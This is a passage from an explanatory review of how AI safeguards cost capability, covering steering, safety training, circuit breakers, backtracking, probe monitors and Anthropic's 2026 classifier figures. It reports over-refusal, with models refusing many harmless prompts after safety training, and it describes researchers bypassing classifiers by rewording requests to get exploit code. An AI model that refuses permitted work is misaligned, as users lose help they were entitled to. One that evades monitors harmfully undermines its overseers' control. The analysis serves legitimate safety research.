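A detector that classified whole responses could trigger steering much less often. If it wrongly triggered steering on 0.05% of harmless responses, and steering lowered accuracy on those responses by 16 points, average accuracy across harmless traffic would fall by 0.008 points. That drop would be too small to detect on an ordinary benchmark, but wrongly flagged users would still get the full 16-point loss.

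Steering is also less effective if it starts only after a detector flags the response, because the model has already read the request without it. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the response tokens on Llama-3.3-70B, honesty rose from 24 to between 38 and 42, well short of the 62 to 77 they reached by steering the prompt as well. An operator could make up the difference by steering more strongly, at greater risk to coherence, or by having the model reread the request with steering on.

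### Disturbing less of the model

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. An older method, Slerp, rotates the activation towards the target direction while keeping its length fixed. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea with COAST, which looks for the least disruptive rotation that achieves the required amount of steering.

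COAST first scales the activation $h$ and the target direction $d$ to length 1. It then looks for a new activation $x$ that minimises

$$(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x \rVert = 1, \quad d^\top x = c$$

The number $c$ sets how closely the new activation must align with the target direction. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over activations from ordinary text, and it increases the penalty for changes in directions where those activations are typically large.

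For example, suppose an activation has three components. The first lies along the target direction and is 0, the second is 0.6 and the third is 0.8. Raising the first to 0.6 without changing the activation's length requires shrinking the other two. Slerp shrinks both by a fifth, to 0.48 and 0.64. If the average squared size of the second component in ordinary text is 100 times that of the third, COAST leaves the second at almost exactly 0.6 and cuts the third to 0.53. This shrinks the third component more than slerp does, but ordinary text depends on it less.

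Nguyen and colleagues tested the steering method COAST by making four models comply with harmful requests, the reverse of what a safety system would do. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate on general benchmarks than models steered with plain vector addition. COAST made generation 0.9–4.0% slower than no steering.

COAST's results are much closer to Slerp's. Averaged over the steering strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points on any of the four models, and each method was ahead on two. Their compliance rates differed by at most about two points. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so these differences are too small to favour either method. Most of COAST's advantage over plain addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which Slerp, a simpler method, also does.

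The quantity that COAST minimises could still be useful as a warning. On Qwen2.5-14B, it correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Some correlation is inevitable, since stronger steering both raises this quantity and lowers accuracy. But an operator can calculate it from the activations alone and use it to reject bad settings before running any benchmark.

Izawa and colleagues also reduced the disturbance by steering fewer parts of the model. They suspected that changing the residual stream amplifies unrelated information, because the stream combines the output of every earlier layer. In each of their two main models, they found three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) with a particularly large influence on persona, and they steered only those heads.

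Researchers compared steering methods by the average persona strength each could produce while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona on Qwen2.5-7B, steering the residual stream in the usual place scored 17.8, while steering three attention heads scored 60.7. Across Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions included attempts to amplify harmful personas on Llama-3.1-8B.

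This remedy looks better suited to changing tone than to withholding hazardous knowledge. When the researchers disabled the heads, the persona faded but MMLU scores stayed stable, so the heads seem to contribute little to what the model knows. Steering them might make a model less sycophantic, but it probably wouldn't remove laboratory details from an answer about viruses. The heads may also be harder to isolate in larger models, since Izawa and colleagues found them spread over several layers in models with 12 billion and 30 billion parameters.

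### A fixed limit on lost ability

Raj's approach is to decide in advance how much ability the model may lose, then choose the strength that changes the behaviour most within that limit. If $G(\alpha)$ is the gain in the behaviour and $\varepsilon$ the permitted loss, the rule is

$$\max_{\alpha}\, G(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Here $L_k(\alpha)$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy on test $k$, used as a cautious estimate of that change. The three protected tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). Raj applied the rule to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 combinations. Raj then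 fixed the settings and checked them on new questions.

| Permitted loss | Combinations where the rule chose to steer | Settings that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

A setting passed the second check if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on all three tests. With a 1-point limit, the rule selected no steering in more than half of the combinations, and most of the settings it did select failed the second check. Nearly all of those settings still changed the behaviour, so the failures came mainly from lost ability.

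Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may be statistical noise. If steering changes whether 6% of 1,500 answers are correct, half for better and half for worse, accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is still more than a point below zero, so the setting fails. A developer who wants such a strict limit needs many more test questions.

The limit also protects only the abilities that the developer measures. Even with the 3-point limit on the protected tests, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Raj had left out of the rule. The decline was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations, because each test used just 64 questions. In the three protected tests, a model chooses between given options, whereas GSM8K requires it to work through several steps, and one bad step can spoil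 the answer. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6% on average and tended to rise more when $\eta$ was larger.

Multiple-choice tests also can't detect when a model fails to finish a written answer. Raj generated 288 sets of three written responses, one without steering and two with steering in opposite directions. In 12 sets, at least one response was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, with settings that had met the 3-point limit when Raj chose them.

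## What safety training costs, and how it compares

An operator can switch steering off, but safety training changes the weights the model uses for every request, so it also affects answers to questions about tax law or sorting algorithms. The capability lost to training therefore tends to be spread across all the model's work. A monitor reduces capability on the requests it flags and leaves other answers unchanged apart from any delay.

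Two safeguards can lose the same number of correct answers on average but spread those losses very differently among users. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a harmless question, and a model with no safeguards answers 600 of them correctly. Safety training that lowers accuracy by three percentage points produces 30 more wrong answers, scattered across all subjects, and the people who get them can't tell why they are wrong. A monitor that wrongly stops 5% of the responses affects 50 people, about 30 of whom would have received a correct answer. Those 50 people mostly work close to restricted subjects, and they can usually see that something stopped the response.

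If $a$ is the model's accuracy without safeguards and $t$ is the accuracy lost through training, a monitor does the same average damage when its false positive rate is

$$f = \frac{t}{a}$$

This rough conversion between the two kinds of capability loss assumes that a stopped user gets nothing and that the monitor stops easy and hard questions equally often.

Safety training also teaches the model to refuse, and the effects of over-refusal are concentrated among mostly the same people as those of false stops. Refusal rates for trained models don't count responses blocked before output or stopped partway through.

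### Measured safety taxes

Researchers call the general ability that a model loses through safety training the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

$$\mathcal{T} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is its weights before safety training, and $\theta$ is its weights afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on the "alignment tax", in which Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

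Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. One version of the training data, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The reasoning score in the table is the average of three tests in mathematics and science, and the harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

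| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its score by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points, and the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. By the formula above, a monitor would have to stop about 11% of harmless questions to lower the average score as much as SafeChain did, and 49% to match DirectRefusal. Commercial monitors stop far fewer, although the best measured ones cover a much narrower range of harm.

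The loss varied by task. With DirectRefusal, accuracy fell by 43 points on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and by 23 points on GPQA. The third test, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% with SafeChain is a difference of three problems.

A careful developer would probably lose less capability than these figures suggest. Safety training was a separate last stage, with no mathematics or other harmless work mixed in to preserve the model's skills. The loss also depended heavily on how well the data suited the model. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and training another DeepSeek model on it lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point. Training LIMO-32B, which had a different training history, on the same data lowered its GPQA score by 8 points and did not reduce its harmful score.

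### Why unfamiliar training data costs more

Huang and colleagues suspected that a model loses less capability when the safety data resembles its own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by asking a model to rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite was too long or turned into commentary on the task, they kept the original.

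This might help because the training penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. The penalty is about 0.1 at a probability of 90% and about 2.3 at 10%, so unfamiliar phrasing changes the weights much more, even if it teaches the model nothing more about safety.

Xie and colleagues used s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8 on reasoning and scored 38.3 on safety before safety training. They compared original and rewritten versions of three safety datasets.

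| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the R1-ACT data doubled the reasoning score with no loss of safety. Much of the capability lost in the earlier experiments therefore came from the wording of the data and not from safety itself. The best result in the table is still 9 points below the original model. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. The model may already have been able to recognise harmful requests, in which case much of the training in such experiments damages the model without adding much safety.

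In a related approach, *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusal, collects the safety reasoning the model then writes, and trains the unsteered model on that text. Developers can filter out any incoherent text caused by steering before training, so it doesn't reach users.

Some conflict between refusal and reasoning may remain whatever the wording. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared two directions in a model's activations, one separating refusals from compliance and the other separating correct from incorrect reasoning. In the middle and later layers of two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the directions had an average cosine of about −0.13, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. Better reasoning therefore came with a small shift away from refusal. Cosine is symmetric, so a push towards refusal should also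 shift activations slightly away from good reasoning. Most of that push would be unrelated to the reasoning direction, which fits the evidence that developers can remove much of the capability loss but leaves room for a small remainder.

### Less lost ability, more refusals

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the remaining conflict during training. At each step, their method works out how the safety examples would change the weights ($g_s$) and how a set of reasoning examples would change them ($g_r$). If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that opposes the reasoning change:

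$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a model has only two weights. If the reasoning examples would change them by $(1, 0)$ and the safety examples by $(-1, 2)$, the corrected safety change is $(0, 2)$. This still moves the second weight towards safety but no longer reverses the reasoning examples' change to the first. The protection is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training examples.

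With the correction, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score over five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 73.4 to 73.8. Sun and colleagues describe the tax as effectively eliminated, but the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, still fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Without the correction it fell to 32.5, so the correction prevented only a small part of that drop.

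Over-refusal was the larger drawback. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts from three tests of over-refusal. A trained version, with safety results matching those of the model in the ability tests, refused 47.7%. When the researchers added harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts to the training data, the rate fell to 22.3%, and the average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores, which barely changed, would miss that the model still refused roughly one in five of these harmless prompts.

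*C-ΔΘ* (2026) shows a milder version of this pattern. The method edits only the weights that drive refusal, for one category of harm at a time. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the edits raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.4% to between 3.4% and 11.4%, depending on the category. MMLU scores didn't fall, and school mathematics scores changed by less than two points.

Safety training spreads the loss of ability more widely than a monitor does, but this difference is smaller for newer training methods than for older ones. As developers reduce the general loss, more of what is left falls on people who ask about subjects close to restricted ones, as it does with a monitor. Over-refusal may also be harder to correct in a trained model, because an operator can change a monitor's threshold at once but usually has to retrain a model to make it refuse less.

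### Circuit breakers

Some training methods make a model interrupt its own harmful answers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful answers. This works without a separate monitor checking the text. When the model starts a harmful answer, it often writes incoherent text instead of finishing.

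The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful responses, and the other contains ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals that should stay as they are. If $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activation for a text $x$ and $h(x)$ is the new model's, the two parts of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\, \cos(h_0(x_s), h(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_0(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert_2$$

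The first part of the loss, $\mathcal{L}_s$, applies to harmful text $x_s$. It falls to zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one, and so no longer points in the direction that led to the harmful answer. The second part, $\mathcal{L}_r$, applies to harmless text $x_r$ and penalises any change in the activation. Training minimises $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$, starting with all the weight on the first part and shifting gradually until the two count equally.

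The training hardly changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Across ten ways of trying to elicit harmful answers, from plain requests to direct manipulation of the model's activations, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

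But the share of WildChat prompts refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, so the extra refusals affected 4% of prompts. By the exchange formula, a loss of 0.5 points from 68.8 lowers average performance only as much as false stops on 0.7% of harmless questions.

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger increase in refusals of harmless prompts after adapting circuit breakers to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refusals rose from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench and from 14% to 52% on PHTest, a similar set, while MMLU fell only from 68.3 to 67.7. On a Mistral model, refusals on OR-Bench rose from 4% to 55%. The paper's examples of harmless questions that models wrongly refuse include one about how methamphetamine damages the body.

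The researchers traced these refusals to activations for borderline harmless questions, which lie close to those for harmful ones. Training that disrupts the harmful activations also disrupts some of the borderline ones. To counter this, they added a third term to the loss that separates the activations for borderline questions from those for refusals. With this change, OR-Bench refusals on the Llama model returned to 8%, and attacks succeeded about as rarely as with ordinary circuit breakers. PHTest refusals were still at 29%, about twice the original rate.

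If a circuit breaker activated by mistake, it could confuse the nursing student more than a refusal would, because the answer might begin well and then turn into nonsense. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when the breaker has activated, so that the software can end the response and show an explanation. That would add a runtime monitor to a method designed to work without one.

### Models that start again

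In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to backtrack by writing a special reset token when their own answer became unsafe, then starting a new one. Software removes everything up to that token before returning the response, but the discarded text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer answer.

In the first stage of training, the model sees a prompt $x$ followed by the beginning of an unsafe answer $y^-$, and learns to continue with the reset token $R$ and a safe answer $y^+$. It also learns to give the safe answer from the start:

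$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta\big(R,\, y^+ \mid x,\, \text{start of } y^-\big) - \log p_\theta\big(y^+ \mid x\big)$$

The loss leaves out the probability of the unsafe beginning, so the model doesn't learn to write it. After this stage, Llama-3-8B reset only 0.2% of its answers to harmful test prompts. After a second stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, it reset 49.9%. Unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same training without backtracking.

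Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the resets were false alarms. The training pairs meant to discourage needless resets may explain why. In those pairs, the worse answer abandons a safe beginning and then becomes harmful. None of the worse answers abandons a safe beginning for another safe answer, so the training does little to discourage that kind of reset.

A false reset is usually less disruptive than a false stop. The model still writes an answer, so the user loses only time, unless the second attempt is unnecessarily cautious. On the harmful test prompts, resets delayed the first usable token by about a second on average and reduced the useful text produced per second by about 12%. Zhang and colleagues could remove most of this slowdown by making the reset token slightly less likely during generation, with little change in safety. Making it much less likely doubled the rate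 of unsafe answers. Operators can adjust this likelihood after training, much as they can adjust a monitor's threshold.

The models almost never reset on ordinary tests. With backtracking, the Llama model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.68 to 7.12, but the smaller Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 5.20 to 4.96, so the effect on ability is unclear. Backtracking also complicates streaming, because a product that shows text immediately has to erase it after a reset.

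Restarting also becomes more wasteful as answers get longer. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that one bad phrase could mean discarding pages of good text, and lets the model go back to any earlier point and replace only what is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) makes this more efficient by having the model state the type of violation and how far to go back, without first rewriting the offending passage.

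### Rewarding a safe partial answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training tries to avoid the choice between a full answer and none. Yuan and colleagues taught models to choose between three responses. The model answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance where detail would be dangerous, and refuses with an explanation and alternatives where even general help would be unsafe. Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour with the reward

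$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness of the answer and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Because the reward multiplies the two scores, a very helpful answer can't make up for being unsafe. Suppose a detailed laboratory protocol scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation.

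In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained to comply or refuse, gave all the calculations when the question sounded like an engineering problem and refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, declined to give the numbers, named the relevant safety standards and offered a circuit template that a professional could fill in from the manufacturer's data.

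The researchers also compared two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and generated four answers to each. Safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. It also made the answers substantially more helpful.

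This is good evidence that refusals withhold more than they need to. It is weaker evidence about the safety tax, because the prompts all concerned safety, not mathematics or programming. The helpfulness scores also counted only the answers that graders judged safe, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of answers. A partial answer can also fail the person who asked. For example, a licensed pyrotechnician who needs to know the current for a particular igniter gets a polite answer that leaves it out.

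### Removing knowledge before training

Developers can also remove hazardous documents from the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Whoever runs such a model can leave out the monitor and may be able to train away its refusals, but teaching it hazardous knowledge it never had should be harder.

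Filtering causes no false stops and needs no extra computation while the model writes. But the model lacks the knowledge that was filtered out, which affects everyone who needs it, whatever their reason. If the filter removed papers on how viruses lose their strength, the nursing student's answer could be vague or wrong, as with mild steering. A developer also couldn't relax a threshold to make an exception for a vetted vaccine researcher. The researcher would need a different model or have to supply the missing documents.

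A broad benchmark is unlikely to show much of this loss, because few of its questions depend on any one group of documents. To find it, developers have to test subjects closely related to the filtered one, such as immunology and ordinary virology.

### Monitors and training on the same model

The closest comparison of a monitor with safety training comes from Zou and colleagues, who tested probes and a safety training method called circuit breakers on the same models. They trained both on the same data and stopped a response if a probe flagged any token in it. They then set each probe's threshold so that the share of WildChat prompts refused was about the same as with circuit breakers. The refusal rates for the probes include both these mid-response stops and the model's own refusals.

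| Model | Safeguard | WildChat prompts refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original model | 2.0% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Small neural-network probe | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Circuit breaker | 3.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original model | 2.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Linear probe | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Small neural-network probe | 6.2% | 6.8% |
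| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breaker | 6.2% | 3.1% |

The last column averages results for plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. Circuit breakers prevented more harm than the probes on both models, at nearly equal rates of refusal. The difference was small on Mistral, where the neural-network probe did better against two of the four attacks. The test somewhat favoured the probes, because the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to evade them.

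On the other hand, a probe leaves every unflagged answer unchanged, whereas circuit breakers slightly lowered Llama's general scores. The comparison doesn't combine the two effects in one measure of lost ability. It also allowed extra refusals on 1.4–4% of prompts, far above the rates companies use for their monitors, and the ranking could change at stricter thresholds.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared monitors with the refusals that models had already learned. The researchers tested 15 models on 2,248 reworded requests, some harmful requests in disguise and some harmless requests that sounded alarming. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. As in the earlier study, the researchers matched false alarms, here by letting each monitor flag as many harmless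 requests as the model had refused. All of these figures are for requests blocked before any output.

Latent Guard, a monitor that reads activations, caught 23% of the harmful requests when it read the end of the user's message. It caught 44% when it read the point just before the reply, where activations already reflect the model's decision whether to refuse. Much of the monitor's apparent advantage over the model arose because the study counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. The monitor largely duplicated decisions that the model had already been trained to make.

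Monitors and trained refusals can also affect different harmless users. Some probes in that study caught far more harm than the models' refusals did when the researchers set the threshold using harmless requests with violent-sounding words. But at that threshold, a linear probe reading the end of the message flagged 59% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while the models refused about 4% of them.

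*Steer2Edit* (2026) compares steering with permanent edits to a model's weights at nearly equal levels of safety. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edited model reached 88.2% safety under two attacks and averaged 28.0% on three tests of ability. The steering method AUSteer, at its strongest setting, reached 87.5% safety but averaged only 16.0% on ability. A gentler setting of AUSteer scored 30.2% on ability but only 77.2% on safety. The edits therefore preserved more ability at high safety, although the two methods also altered different parts of the model, which may account for some of the difference.

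Other results favour steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which steering changed sycophancy about as effectively as training did and left general knowledge intact. Sycophancy may be easier to adjust without side effects than resistance to attack.

*COMPASS* (2026) compared safety training with filters for agents that search the web, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The filters checked the query or the retrieved documents before the final answer. They reduced harm only a little, sometimes made the agent less helpful, and increased running time by up to 11.6 times. The trained agent produced the least harm and remained competitive on helpfulness. Because the safety levels differed, these results don't show how much helpfulness each approach would lose for the same protection. The delay also reflects those particular filters more than monitoring in general,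 since probes that reuse the model's activations add only about 2%.

None of these 2026 studies measures how much harmless work a monitor that stops answers midway spoils compared with safety training at the same level of safety. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) says a direct comparison is difficult because developers usually apply runtime methods to models that have already been through safety training. It combines the two approaches instead. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) also lacks a comparison with models that acquired the same behaviour through training alone.

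The overlap also makes published safety scores hard to interpret. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two guardrails that looked almost equally effective on one model, with 100 and 91 refusals out of 100 responses. The first guardrail had blocked 99 of the requests itself, while the second had blocked none, so all 91 of its refusals came from the model's own training. Developers can distinguish the two sources at no extra cost by counting the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's refusals, since a blocked response never reaches the user. The same count on harmless requests would show how much over-refusal comes from each.

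## What AI companies report about monitors in service

A company that runs a monitor on live traffic can see every block, including those that disrupt ordinary work. In 2026, Anthropic published a series of figures on such blocks for Claude Fable 5 and its successor. It releases each model under two names. Claude Fable is open to anyone, and its monitors block or redirect work on certain subjects. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser monitors, available only to approved users. Both versions share the same training, so any real difference in ability between them comes from the monitors.

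### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Experiments count every flag on a harmless request as a mistake, but Anthropic flags some harmless requests deliberately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts requests into four groups by how dangerous they look: clearly harmless, probably harmless, ambiguous, and clearly dangerous. A request to find security vulnerabilities is ambiguous because it could come from a defender or an attacker, while a request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly dangerous. Anthropic wants to stop the ambiguous and dangerous requests, but it sets its classifiers to also flag the probably harmless ones, which carry a small chance of harm. It calls this group the safety margin.

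The margin lets the classifier block harmful requests even when it scores them too low. Suppose it scores requests from 0 to 100 and the ambiguous ones start at 50. If the threshold is also 50, an attacker can reword a request that scores 60 so that it scores 40, and the model will answer. If the threshold is 20, the reworded request is still blocked. Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks shift the model's behaviour only slightly, so they don't get an attacker past the margin. The lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 20 and 50.

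For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and in biology it blocked almost everything. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, biologists lost little, because their work would have gone to a weaker model either way, and everyone else got the new model sooner. This is a good argument for starting with a broad classifier, but it gets weaker after the date when the more precise one would have been ready, and outsiders can't check when that would have been.

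The margin also makes "false positive" ambiguous. In June, Anthropic used the term for blocks inside the margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". That seems to exclude blocks inside the margin, which Anthropic intends. Users lose the answer under either definition, but under the second, a company could double the number of harmless requests it blocks without raising its false positive rate.

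### The launch figure

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they triggered, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said that in sessions without this fallback, Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. The 5% figure includes both requests blocked before any output and answers stopped midway, and both correct and mistaken flags.

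The 5% figure also counts sessions, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's narrower classifiers flagged in December 2025. If flags were independent and every session had 10 requests, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.5% of requests, ten times the earlier rate. With 100 requests per session, it would mean about 0.05%, the same as the earlier rate. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model, so a fallback on the first message affects more responses than one on the last, but both count as one session.

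Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a chemist would have run into the safeguards far more often than someone drafting contracts, who might never have seen them. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the launch "deliberately more conservative". Some legitimate scientific and security work could therefore go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic published the 5% figure on the day of release, based on what it called early data, so it can't reflect much public use.

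### The suspension and a stricter classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

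When Anthropic announced the model's return, it disclosed that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gave no rate and did not distinguish early blocks from responses stopped partway through.

By Anthropic's account, the direct benefit was small. Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Requests that Fable 5 blocked went to Opus 4.8, so programmers were interrupted more often to guard against something the fallback model could already do. The stricter classifier may still have been worthwhile if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls.

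### Two reductions, each described in two ways

Over the following weeks Anthropic consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. The company checked that the new version still generally fired on dangerous and dual-use research. It released this version on its apps and platform on 6 August, with versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. In September it released Fable 5.1 with a revised cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives figures for both changes, and its biology figure differs subtly from the one given in August.

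| Announced | Subject | Reduction | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Biology | About 85% | Biology-related fallbacks, in Anthropic's testing |
| September | Biology | 85% | Flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine |
| September | Cybersecurity | 60% | False positives |
| September | Cybersecurity | About 60% | All interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent |

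None of these figures separates blocks before output from stops during it.

The two biology figures measure different things. If 800 of 1,000 biology fallbacks were on harmless elementary questions and 200 were on professional research that Anthropic still means to block, cutting the first group by 85% would leave 120 and bring the total down to 320, a reduction of only 68%. The total could also fall by 85% only if nearly all the fallbacks were on elementary questions or if the blocks on research fell just as steeply. Or Anthropic may have made one measurement and described it in two ways.

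The same question applies to the cybersecurity figures, because one covers only false positives and the other covers all flags. Both could fall by 60% if nearly every flag was a false positive, which is plausible when harmful requests are rare. But Anthropic also changed the rules to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was meant to refuse, and it says this explains part of the drop in false positives. Users benefit either way, but a rule change isn't evidence that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

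Anthropic compares the new interventions with those from "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the stricter July version. If the July version had raised interventions by half, a 60% cut from there would leave them only 40% below the launch level.

Researchers in biology and drug development lost the most in June and gained the least in August. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist might therefore hardly notice the 85% reduction, although it would be noticeable to a patient asking about a blood test.

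### Tests on work known to be harmless

A flag rate on live traffic doesn't show which flags were wrong, so Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on sessions already identified as harmless. It sampled real cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as fixing known vulnerabilities or responding to an incident. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic had again chosen a wide safety margin, citing the model's greater ability in cybersecurity. The results don't show whether the blocks came before or during the response.

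The selection probably makes the monitor look better than it is. If the grading model and the classifier both wrongly label a defensive session as an attack, the sample omits that session and the error isn't counted. The sample also omits sessions that mix defence with something ambiguous, even when the user is honest. And because it contains only security work, it can't show whether Anthropic fixed the problems that the July classifier caused in ordinary coding.

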